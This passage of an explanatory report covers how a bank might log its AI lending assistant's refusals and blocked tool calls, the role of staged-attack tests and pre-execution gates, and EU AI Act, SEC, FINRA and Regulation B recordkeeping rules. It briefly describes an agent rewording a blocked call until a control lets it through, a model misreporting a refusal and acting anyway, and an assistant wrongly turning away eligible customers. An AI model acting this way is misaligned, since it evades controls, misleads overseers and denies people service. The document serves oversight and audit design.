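The calls balance, since two of the three proposed calls were executed and one failed. The refused letter has no call, so it would again go unrecorded if the bank counted only calls. The request's outcome should therefore list both the filed application and the refused letter. The bank can't create this list when the message arrives, because someone or something has to interpret the message first. The arrival entry should contain the whole message, and the bank can add the list later.

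Each retry should refer to the call it replaces, so that a reviewer can distinguish an agent that corrects a typing error from one that keeps changing a blocked call until a control lets it through. A request can end as "carried out" even though a control blocked two of its calls, so the number of blocked calls will differ from the number of blocked requests. A customer who tries again with a different income is making a new request, and the bank needs a session or customer identifier to connect it to the previous one.

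The lending assistant might delegate part of its work, such as asking another agent to verify an employer. The second agent should write its own arrival entry, linked to the original request. If the second agent refuses, the lending assistant may still complete the application by asking for a payslip instead. The bank should count delegated requests separately from customers' requests, or one loan application could appear as two. If another company runs the second agent, the bank should at least record the request it sent and the response it received.

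**Unfinished requests.** If the assistant asks for the customer's income and she closes the app, the log entry stays open. The runtime needs a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, after which it records the request as abandoned. The bank also has to decide whether a customer's answer to a question continues the old request or starts a new one. Either choice can work, but if the bank changes it mid-year, the monthly figures from before and after the change can't be compared.

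Counting at two levels also exposes the contradiction that Cartagena and Teixeira measured, because an auditor can search for requests marked "refused" that have an executed call attached. Some of these calls will be harmless lookups, but an executed `submit_application` would need an explanation.

### Testing controls with staged attacks

A log of real requests can't show whether a control would work against an attack that nobody has tried. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes a signed record called a Refusal Digest that is meant to show this. The draft concerns systems that govern what agents may do, and most of what it calls refusals would be blocks in this report's terms.

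To produce a digest, an operator runs a published set of attacks, each against a fresh, isolated copy of the system. For each attack, the digest contains the exact error the system returned, the types of event a successful attack would have created, and the complete signed log of the attempt. At the bank, one attack might try to file a €60,000 application without an officer's approval. If it succeeded, it would create an "application filed" event, so a verifier would check that the log doesn't contain one.

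A dishonest operator could run the tests once and present the same log every month. To prevent this, each run has a seed, a 32-byte value from which the system derives identifiers and the order of some steps. A verifier can recompute these from the seed, so last month's log won't match this month's digest. If an attack succeeds, the digest has to record it, and its signature is still valid. A verifier therefore has to check both that the digest is genuine and that the system rejected every attack.

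The operator still tests its own system. Sabey acknowledges that the format doesn't prove which version was tested, so the operator could attack a well-protected copy while customers use a weaker one. A missing log entry also proves little if the system can act without logging. An independent tester would reduce both problems, and Sabey plans for one to countersign future digests.

The bank could use Kamimura's format to count the real customers it turned away, and Sabey's to show that its approval limit worked against a known attack on a particular day.

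### Where should the bank capture attempts?

The arrival entry can only cover requests that reach the software that writes it. Four places are worth comparing:

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Every prompt and reply that passes through it, including refusals in prose | Model traffic on other routes, requests that the app rejects first, blocks in the runtime |
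| Agent runtime | Messages, replies, proposed calls and its own blocks | Requests that the app rejects first, requests lost before they reach it |
| Gate before execution | Proposed calls and the decision to allow, block or hold each one | Refusals without a call, calls that bypass the gate |
| Decline tool | Refusals that the model reports | Refusals that it doesn't report, stops by the provider's filters |

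A gateway alone would overcount requests, because each tool result leads to another prompt. The runtime should therefore pass the request number to the gateway with every prompt. The gateway's record is then a useful check on the runtime's log, because the two come from different programs.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source gate that holds each tool call until it has been checked. The gate modifies the software library the agent uses to communicate with the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the gate extracts the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns for known risks such as database attacks, and applies the organisation's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and writes the decision to a signed hash chain.

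In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. One of the paper's charts gives a slightly different median, 8.1 milliseconds. Both medians are tiny compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that Yuan and colleagues give as typical for a model's reply. Nian and colleagues also cite 8.3 milliseconds as evidence that such controls are practical, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the figure comes from the same test and Yuan and Zhao co-wrote both papers. The Aegis figures exclude time spent waiting for a human reviewer, for which Aegis allows up to five minutes.

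Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries containing the word "OR", which also occurs in a common attack. The researchers accept that some attacks would probably get through in a larger and more varied set. An application with an income of €52,000 contains no suspicious text, so this kind of gate would stop it only if the bank added a rule for such cases.

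A more basic limitation is that Aegis acts only when a reply contains a tool call, so it records nothing when the model refuses in words. It also misses calls made outside the modified library. The bank could use a gate to record blocked calls, but it would need the runtime or gateway to record refusals.

**A decline tool.** The bank could instead give the model a tool whose only purpose is to report a refusal. The instructions would tell the model to call it whenever it declines all or part of a request:

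```json
{
  "id": "call_0244",
  "name": "decline_request",
  "input": {
    "declined_part": "State income as 52000 euros",
    "reason_code": "conflicts_with_documents",
    "offered_instead": "Apply with the income on the payslip"
  }
}
```

The tool only writes an entry. Because the model reports a refusal through a tool call, the existing audit log can record it without new software for reading replies. This also works for partial refusals, because the model can file the application with one call and use another to report that it declined the letter.

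The weakness of this method is that it relies on the model to call the tool and report accurately. The model may decline in words without calling the tool, or leave out part of a task without classifying the omission as a refusal. If a provider's filter cuts off the reply, the call may never arrive. The model could also report a refusal and then file the application anyway. The reason code has the same limits as any other explanation a model gives.

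Adding the tool could change how often the assistant refuses. An easy way to decline might make it refuse more, but Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused less when the prompt listed tools, even if it still asked for a written answer. The bank should compare refusal rates with and without the tool before relying on it.

A stricter version would require every turn to end with a call to a `close_request` tool, with a field for the outcome. Since developers can force a model to call a tool, this would greatly reduce unreported refusals. The model could still enter the wrong outcome, and a crash or filter could still prevent the call. The runtime should therefore log the request's arrival itself and treat the model's report as one piece of evidence about how the request ended.

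### Who decides that a reply is a refusal?

A program can write the arrival entry whenever a message arrives, but recording the outcome takes judgement because the outcome can be unclear. When Reuters tested Grok, the reporters failed to get the image they wanted in 24 of 98 attempts, but Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases, according to the Irish Examiner. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error, or produced pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated.

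In Kamimura's format, a generic error could be logged as DENY if a filter caused it, or as ERROR if the system failed. A picture of the wrong person might be logged as GENERATE, although a safeguard could also have caused it. Outsiders can't tell what the cause was, so a provider that wanted to appear less restrictive, or more reliable, could choose the label that suited it.

The bank has four main ways to label replies.

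**The provider's signal** is cheap and usually precise about the provider's own filters, but it misses most refusals in ordinary prose.

**Text patterns** also need few resources, and anyone can rerun them and get the same result. They miss unfamiliar wording and can flag a quotation as a refusal, as when the assistant explains that "we cannot accept applications from people under 18". They can also create false differences between groups. If the bank's list contained only German phrases, it would find the 20 refusals to German speakers in the uneven month but miss all 80 to French speakers, hiding the problem the auditor was looking for.

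**A second model** can recognise refusals phrased in new ways and compare the reply with the request, so it is more likely to notice a partial refusal. But it can misread polite advice as a refusal, or make the same mistakes as the first model if both come from the same provider.

**A human reviewer** can weigh the context and consult the lending rules, but is slow, has to read customers' private messages, and may disagree with colleagues about borderline cases.

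Even small error rates can distort the count, because most replies aren't refusals. In the mixed month, the assistant produced 960 replies, of which 60 were refusals. Suppose a second model finds 95% of the refusals and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies:

0.95 × 60 + 0.02 × 900 = 57 + 18 = 75

The bank would report 75 refusals instead of 60, and 18 of the 75 (24%) would be other replies wrongly counted as refusals. Suppose a search for phrases finds 70% of the refusals and wrongly flags 1% of the other replies. The bank would then report 51 refusals, made up of 42 real ones and 9 errors. These error rates are invented, but they show how one reasonable method can report almost 50% more refusals than another on the same month's data. A bank that switches from the phrase search to the first method should not report the higher count as a rise in refusals.

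People can estimate these errors by reading a sample of replies. The sample should include both flagged and unflagged replies, since missed refusals are only in the unflagged group. This takes a lot of reading when misses are rare. In the example, the second model missed three refusals among 885 unflagged replies, and a reviewer who read 200 of those at random would find none of the three almost half the time. Reading more of the replies that contain no tool call would be more efficient, because full refusals are more common there.

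The bank should store the label separately from the reply, along with the name and version of whatever assigned it. The bank can then relabel old replies when it finds a better method. Corrections are awkward under Kamimura's rule, which counts a second outcome for the same attempt as an error. The SCITT standard allows a later statement to supersede an earlier one, so the bank could add a correction that refers to the original outcome and keep both in the log. The completeness check would count only the original.

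An accurate label still doesn't show that the assistant was right to refuse. Kamimura writes that a record establishes that "a refusal was claimed and when". If one customer tried to inflate his income and the assistant misunderstood another's honest request, the two entries can have the same fields, and both can have valid signatures and receipts. A DENY also doesn't prove that nothing else happened, because the system could have produced the content anyway without logging it.

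Kamimura's format makes refusals especially hard to judge because it prohibits storing the original prompt and keeps only a fingerprint of it. An auditor could count the refusals and, if a customer had saved their request, check its wording against the fingerprint. But the auditor couldn't read the other requests to decide whether the assistant had treated those customers correctly.

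## What does the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to log?

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's most general logging rule for AI, will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The article doesn't mention agents, tool calls or refusals, so a bank has to work out from the rule's purposes whether its log must cover the customers its assistant turned away.

### What Article 12 asks for

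*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. Most systems must be able to record any events relevant to three purposes given in the Act, which doesn't list the events themselves.

| Purpose | What it means | Possible example at the lending assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks and substantial modifications | A risk is possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for the system's purpose. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters that purpose | Applications from one group of customers fail far more often than others |
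| Post-market monitoring | The system's provider collects data after release to check that the system still complies | Wrong loan amounts become more common after an update |
| Monitoring by the deployer | The organisation using the system watches how it operates | Branch staff notice that the assistant ignores payslips |

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Logs for these systems must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. At least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

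Even this list requires more detail about matches than about non-matches. If the system compares 5,000 faces with a watchlist and finds three matches, only the images of those three people must be logged. Leaving out the other 4,997 makes sense for privacy, but an investigator who suspects that the system missed someone would have only the times of use and the name of the database.

### Which agents are high-risk?

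The Act classifies systems by what they are for, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it can call tools. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, that may contain high-risk AI.

Annex III includes systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This would cover an agent that assesses housing benefit claims, but not one that only gives out a benefits office's opening hours.

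The lending assistant is harder to classify because Article 6 exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, as long as they don't profile people. If the assistant only collects details and passes them to a loan officer, the bank could argue that it is exempt. But if it turns customers away because their income looks too irregular, it is judging their creditworthiness, whatever the bank designed it to do. A log of refusals is one of the few places where the bank could discover that this is happening.

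Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and sales materials as well as its technical documents, so the bank can't settle the question by calling the assistant a form-filler in those documents. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems but has not finalized them.

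The Act's "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. This may not be the company that supplies the model. A bank that builds its own assistant on another company's model is probably both provider and deployer, and has to meet both sets of duties. If the bank buys a finished assistant from a software vendor, the vendor is normally the provider.

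### Who keeps the logs, and for how long?

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to create logs. Articles 19 and 26, both quoted in the record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), require providers and deployers respectively to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Birkholz and colleagues' draft therefore attributes the six-month minimum to the right part of the Act, but Sharif's does not.

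The requirement covers only logs "under their control", which matters when several companies run parts of an agent. The bank controls its own chat database but not the model company's copy of the conversation. If a vendor hosts the whole assistant, the bank may have few logs to keep unless its contract gives it access.

The six-month minimum is also short for complaints about credit. If the assistant turns a customer away on 3 January 2028 and she complains in August, a deployer that kept logs for only six months may no longer have the record. That deployer could have broken the law even though it met the minimum, because the retention period must also suit the system's purpose.

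Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs as part of their documentation under financial services law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* also quotes a provision under which such deployers fulfil their duty to monitor the system by complying with those governance rules. Neither provision exempts a high-risk lending system from Article 12.

Neither duty to keep logs specifies which events a deployer must keep the system recording. However, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions. If, under those instructions, the bank must keep refusal logging on, switching it off to save storage would be hard to defend.

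### When do the rules apply?

These duties were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
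| Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers of existing systems have until 2 August 2030 |

A bank that launches a lending system in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from these rules as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly. A benefits agency would have to comply by August 2030 whether or not its system's design changes. Few agents stay the same for long, since model companies retire old models and developers rewrite prompts. The transitional rule doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change, and that uncertainty could cost banks a lot of money.

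The Omnibus also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies used when designating the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Being on this list doesn't make agents high-risk or add to what they must log.

### Is a refusal an "event"?

The Act doesn't define "event", so the case for including refusals rests on the purposes in Article 12. In the uneven month, the assistant refused French speakers far more often than German speakers, but the tool log looked normal. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, and a log that can't reveal it fails the first purpose. A refusal can also be a malfunction, for example if an update makes the assistant misread payslips and decline honest applications. The provider would need to know this to monitor performance after release.

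One of AESIA's examples supports this reading. For a system that helps decide staff promotions, the guide suggests logging every candidate's assessment result, along with alerts about patterns such as the frequent promotion of one gender. Such a log would include results for people who were not promoted. AESIA also says a log can contain unauthorised access attempts, which would cover some blocked calls.

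The case for letting a system's provider decide what to log rests on the word "relevant". Lawmakers wrote a minimum list for remote biometric identification and could have written one for credit or benefits, but didn't. AESIA's non-binding guide tells providers to review their measures against each risk and decide whether they need a record as evidence. A provider might conclude that refusing a falsified application is routine, that the stored conversation is enough, or that reviewing a sample of replies each month would reveal any problem. It could also point out that logging more refusals means keeping more personal data.

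Article 12 doesn't limit events to tool calls, so a provider can't leave out refusals merely because no tool ran. For a system that decides on credit or benefits, wrongly turning people away is such an obvious risk that a log with no trace of refusals would be hard to reconcile with the article. But Article 12 doesn't require a separate entry for every refusal, an identifying label, or a count that matches requests with outcomes. Stored conversations might be enough if the provider has a workable way to find the refusals in them.

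*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough where people and high-risk AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight. If a loan officer assumes that the assistant has passed on a customer's application, and the assistant acts as if the customer will go to a branch, a log of each reply may not show who was supposed to act. This is the paper's interpretation of the Act, and no authority has adopted it.

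A recital on the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material lists "refusal training" as a possible safeguard. Recitals explain the law but don't create duties. Under this one, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the creation of such material. A provider could demonstrate this through tests, so the recital doesn't amount to a duty to log refusals, but records of real refusals would be useful evidence.

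The Commission may settle some of these questions, since the Omnibus provides for guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 (including Article 12), 25 and 26.

### What do the draft standards add?

Technical standards may determine much of what providers log. They are voluntary, but if the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two standards on logging are in preparation.

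ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, also lists a final draft rather than a published European standard (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). A second standard, prEN 18229-1, is European and builds on the international one. Smith explains that it supplies the link to the Act that creates the presumption of conformity. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. Companies would then have about six months to adopt it before the first logging duties apply.

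ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of the international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, includes "User request" and "User request outcome" among the triggers for logging. This resembles the two-step log from the previous section. A refusal is an outcome in the ordinary sense, but these headings don't establish that a log must distinguish refusals from answers.

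The draft also makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. A provider could still leave refusals out, but its technical documentation would have to "explain and justify" the criteria it used, which an auditor could then challenge. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists error codes, failed operations, retries and fallback mechanisms among the information to log, but doesn't mention refusals. A log built from that list might record a handover to a second model but miss a written refusal from the first.

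The draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, comes closer to covering refusals. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that this includes an expected change "which does not occur". A customer who asks for a loan expects the assistant to file an application, so a refusal fits this definition well. But the draft's examples concern matters such as sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. The headings for its lists of events cover hazardous situations, modifications and monitoring, and none mentions refused or blocked actions.

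CEN's draft also links how long a provider keeps logs to the harm they might reveal. If the harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. If an agent wrongly refused a benefits claim and a family lost its home as a result, the provider could have to keep the record for much longer than six months.

### Can someone the agent turned away demand an explanation?

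Suppose the assistant tells a customer that it can't take her application because her income is too irregular. Article 86 may entitle her to an explanation from the deployer. As quoted in RGPD's *Article 86*, the right applies when the deployer takes a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

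The bank might reply that it made no decision, because nobody filed an application and a branch would still have accepted one. The customer could answer that the bank let the assistant choose who gets to apply, which had the same result as a rejection. Her argument seems stronger, since otherwise a deployer could avoid giving explanations by having its system turn people away before it opens a case. Her argument would be weaker if she had asked the assistant to falsify her income, or if the assistant had accepted her application on a second try.

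She would also have to show that the assistant falls under Annex III. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that this restriction to high-risk systems and an equivalent right in EU data protection law may limit the practical effect of Article 86.

Article 86 doesn't explicitly require the bank to log refusals, but the bank can't explain a refusal without a record of it, and repeating the model's stated reason may not be enough of an explanation.

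Timing is another obstacle. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus didn't postpone the article itself, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under its transitional rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. Read literally, these rules mean that if a bank's assistant turns a customer away in December 2026, the customer can't yet rely on Article 86 and would have to look to data protection or consumer credit law instead.

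## What do financial regulators expect, and do their rules reach refusals?

US financial regulators have no rule about logging an AI agent's refusals. But their long-standing rules cover customers' messages, securities orders and loan applications, and several apply even when customers don't get what they asked for. These rules are already in force, whereas the AI Act's logging duties for credit scoring start in December 2027.

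Suppose the bank expands to the United States. It uses the same lending assistant there and opens a brokerage whose clients can ask a second assistant to buy or sell shares.

### What a brokerage has to keep

A US brokerage, or broker-dealer, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Two SEC rules set the basic record-keeping duties. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must create, such as a memorandum of each order. Rule 17a-4 specifies how long the firm must keep those records and other material, such as messages.

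Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, require firms to keep communications relating to their "business as such" for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. This covers messages the firm sends and receives, including internal memoranda. FINRA's *Books and Records* gives emails, text messages and chat messages as examples.

The recordkeeping duty applies to messages, whether or not the firm acts on them. If a client's chat with the assistant counts as a communication, the brokerage has to keep both the request and the refusal, even if no tool ran. It doesn't have to label or count the refusal, so an examiner would have to find it among all the other conversations.

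Rule 17a-4 also uses the term "audit trail", but in a narrower sense than this report does. The rule used to require firms to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since the SEC amended it in 2022, firms can instead use a system that tracks every change and deletion, so that an examiner can recreate the original. This makes changes to stored chats detectable, but it doesn't ensure that the record is complete.

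### Are prompts and replies communications?

According to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026), neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether a prompt or its output is a record. *AI Prompts and Responses* (Diamond and Sheridan) sets out the arguments on both sides.

One argument against keeping prompts is that communication takes place between people. An employee who prompts a model is instructing software, much like someone who queries a research database, and firms don't normally keep such queries as communications. A second argument is that many prompts aren't about "business as such". If a compliance officer asks a chatbot to draft a supervisory procedure, the exchange concerns compliance, not securities trading. A third argument is that the rule specifically mentions inter-office memoranda, so these might be the only one-sided messages it covers.

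However, prompts and replies look like other written messages, and they can show how an employee reached a decision and whether they took shortcuts. FINRA also holds firms responsible for their public communications, whether a person or an AI system wrote them, and expects firms to keep records of these communications.

Diamond and Sheridan add that a prompt could be an indirect message to the AI company's employees, who may read some of what users submit. This seems the weakest argument, because hardly anyone who writes a prompt is addressing the provider's staff. By the same reasoning, a web search would be a message to the search engine's engineers.

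A court has made the "business as such" argument harder to rely on. In February 2026 Arete Wealth Management argued that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its text messages, about compliance and outside sales, fell outside the rule. It lost, according to Diamond and Sheridan. The ruling concerned text messages, so it doesn't decide whether a prompt is a communication.

Most of these arguments are about employees who use AI for their own work. When a client writes to the brokerage's assistant, the client is asking the firm for something and the firm is answering. In the podcast *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) treat this as the clearest case. Diana, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says that it is hard to argue that a firm needn't capture its customers' conversations with a chatbot, but that the need to capture those with agents and chatbots that only employees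 use is much more open to dispute.

If a brokerage's assistant tells a client that it can't sell her shares because her account is restricted, the brokerage should assume that Rule 17a-4 requires it to keep the exchange for three years. It is unclear whether the rule applies when an internal agent declines to draft a letter for an employee. Tool calls look even less like communications, since they pass between two programs. The rule may therefore cover the conversation but not the tool call, whereas many agent logs contain only the tool call.

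Firms have not settled on one approach. Saurack says they are moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and that lawyers advise them to do so without waiting for a formal rule. Diana describes a looser practice, in which some organisations leave employees' chats with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in ordinary Microsoft 365 storage for longer than usual, so they at least have them if a regulator asks. He thinks most financial institutions are taking more risk than they normally would because their legal departments don't want to block AI. These are lawyers' impressions of their clients, not survey results.

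### What FINRA suggests

FINRA has said more than the SEC about what an agent's records might contain, but only as advice. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists practices that firms "may want to consider". One is to monitor prompts and outputs, which may include storing logs of both, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs for errors and bias.

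The chapter's section on agents warns that complicated, multi-step tasks can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve people, and how to track the agent's actions and decisions.

FINRA's 2027 oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The report says that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human validation. Its suggested practices include keeping detailed activity logs, limiting agents' access to systems, giving clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments or account changes.

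Neither report makes these suggestions mandatory. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post about the types of agents that firms are exploring, states that it adds no new requirements. But FINRA's existing rules still apply, including Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. A brokerage that can't find out what its assistant told clients would struggle to show that it supervised the assistant.

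The 2026 report refers to a log of prompts and outputs, which would contain a refusal written in prose. The 2027 report refers to an "activity log", which might omit the refusal because a firm could reasonably take "activity" to mean tool calls.

The advice to limit an agent's access makes this more important. If the brokerage's assistant can't reach the trading system, it can respond to a request to sell shares only with text, whether it refuses, gives general information or refers the client to a human broker. Giving an agent fewer tools therefore limits what a firm can learn from the tool log about what clients wanted.

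Saurack reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login credentials and a human manager. With separate credentials, an auditor could distinguish an agent's actions in the logs from those of the employee who started it.

### The industry's case for keeping less

Some of the industry wants the opposite of FINRA's suggestion on prompts and outputs. SIFMA, the main US trade association for brokerages, investment banks and asset managers, asked the SEC in October 2025 to exclude all AI tool inputs and outputs from the retention rules. Its letter, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), also proposes limiting the broker-dealer rule to messages that firms send to customers or prospective customers about their securities business. Firms would still have to supervise their staff and could choose to keep more records.

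SIFMA wants AI material excluded because it does not consist of communications between natural persons, or of messages to or from customers and certain other outside parties. That reasoning makes sense for an employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a report, but not for a client who asks the brokerage's assistant to sell her shares, because the client is a natural person and a customer. The proposed exclusion covers "any" AI tool, so, read literally, it is broader than the reason for it. The SEC could avoid this by excluding only the AI tools that employees use internally.

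SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) presents the results of a follow-up survey. Broker-dealers reported that they each spend between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storing communications. Large firms reported retaining 28 million communications on one typical weekday. 44% of firms had a policy for destroying documents but had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep, which SIFMA attributes to fear of enforcement.

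The survey supports the claim that firms keep more than the rules require, but it isn't a reliable measure of the cost. SIFMA calls its own surveys small and informal, and the respondents belong to an industry that wants the rules changed. SIFMA's statement that large firms may retain over 1 trillion communications a year is also wrong, since 28 million a day over about 250 working days is 7 billion.

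The SEC's estimate is far lower. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* summarises a notice in which the SEC put the average cost of storing documents under Rule 17a-4 at about $5,000 a year for each of 3,298 broker-dealers. That is an industry-wide average for documents the rule requires, while SIFMA's figures come from a few firms and include messages they didn't have to keep. A very large firm could easily spend millions, but $5,000 is probably closer to what a small one spends.

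Neither estimate isolates the cost of keeping AI conversations. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules* reports that the largest firms could save an estimated $5.5 million a year at most by limiting retention to messages that involve registered staff.

One objection to SIFMA's proposal is practical. In a comment to FINRA, Cruz argues that firms can already capture most kinds of communication and shouldn't approve a tool for business use if they can't capture what happens in it. He works for Smarsh, which sells archiving services, so he has an interest in broad rules. A more basic objection is that examiners and investigators rely on these records. In *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025), Gibson Dunn expects some resistance within the SEC for this reason, and because the SEC had already modernised Rule 17a-4 in 2022.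 But it also thinks the chairman and two commissioners may be receptive.

Proskauer (2026) reports that the SEC's July 2026 agenda included a proposal to clarify "business as such", expected in October 2026, though practitioners generally don't give such dates much weight. The SEC does not appear to have published the proposal by early December. A clearer definition of "business as such" might still leave open whether a prompt is a communication at all.

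### Orders that nobody carried out

Broker-dealers must already keep records of securities orders that are never executed. Rule 17a-3, as published in the eCFR, requires them to make a memorandum of each brokerage order, and of any other instruction to buy or sell a security, "whether executed or unexecuted". The memorandum must show the terms, any change or cancellation, the account, and the time the firm received the order.

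Suppose a client writes to the brokerage's assistant, "Sell 200 of my shares in Acme at the market price." The assistant wrongly concludes that her account is restricted and declines. The firm has now received an instruction to sell and has not executed it. On a plain reading of the rule, the firm must make a memorandum of the instruction, even though the assistant never called the trading system.

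The firm could reply that it hasn't received an instruction until its order system accepts one, especially if its terms tell clients so. That argument has some force if the assistant is only meant to answer questions, but much less if the firm advertises it as a way to trade. The client's wording also matters, since "Should I sell my Acme shares?" is a request for advice, not an instruction. Regulators don't seem to have applied the rule to an agent's refusal, so this remains an interpretation.

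A second set of rules covers orders across the whole market. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* describes a central database that covers each order's origination, modification, cancellation, routing and execution. Under FINRA's *6830. Industry Member Data Reporting*, a brokerage's reports begin when it receives or originates the order, and include the customer's identifier at the firm, an order number, and the date and time. Unexecuted orders matter to regulators because some traders mislead others about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel, and a database of completed trades would miss most of this activity.

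But this audit trail also starts with the order. A brokerage's order system would probably generate the reports, so an instruction that the assistant refused in a chat might never get an order number. The firm's database could then record every order from receipt to cancellation and still omit the client who tried to sell her Acme shares. To prevent this omission, the assistant's runtime could create the order memorandum when the client gives the instruction, before the model responds.

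The SEC may replace the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). A commentary on Mondaq describes a 2026 request for public comment in which the SEC asked whether to eliminate the CAT "in favor of developing a different audit trail". Atkins wrote in an August letter that the SEC had already cut the CAT's running costs and stopped firms from reporting personally identifiable information to it (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). The duty to write a memorandum of each order comes from a different rule, so ending the CAT database wouldn't by itself remove that duty.

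### When does a refused loan become a denial?

US lending law comes closest to covering the lending assistant's refusals. Suppose a customer asks the assistant for a $12,000 loan to replace her car. It asks about her income, she says she freelances, and it tells her that her income is too irregular for a loan. The assistant calls no tool, so the loan system has no application, and the bank may believe it hasn't denied a loan.

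Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, could lead to a different conclusion. It defines an application as an oral or written request for credit that follows the lender's procedures. Under the regulation's official commentary, "procedures" include what the lender does in practice, which could weaken any argument the bank might make that its procedure requires a completed form. Whether an inquiry becomes an application also depends on how the lender responds, not on what the consumer says. If the lender evaluates information about her, decides to decline and tells her so, it has treated her inquiry as an application.

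The assistant did all three. The bank would probably have to send her an adverse action notice within 30 days that gives the specific reasons or explains her right to ask for them. It would also have to keep the application and the information it used for 25 months. If its only record is a tool log, the bank won't know it has either duty.

Other conversations would lead to different results:

| What happens in the chat | Likely position under Regulation B | What the record needs to show |
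|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains the bank's interest rates | An inquiry, with no decision about the customer | The question and the answer |
| The assistant weighs her income and declines | A denial, with a notice to follow | What she asked for, what she told the assistant, its reply and the notice |
| She applies but doesn't send a payslip | An incomplete application. The bank can ask for the missing document, or deny the application if it lacks enough information to decide | What was missing, when the bank asked for it and the deadline |
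| She applies and then says that she no longer wants the loan | A withdrawal | Her own words, so that the bank can't relabel a denial |
| The assistant won't state a false income but offers to file the true one | Probably not a denial, because she can still apply | Both the refusal and the offer |
| The assistant says that people on public assistance rarely get loans | Possible unlawful discouragement | The exact wording |

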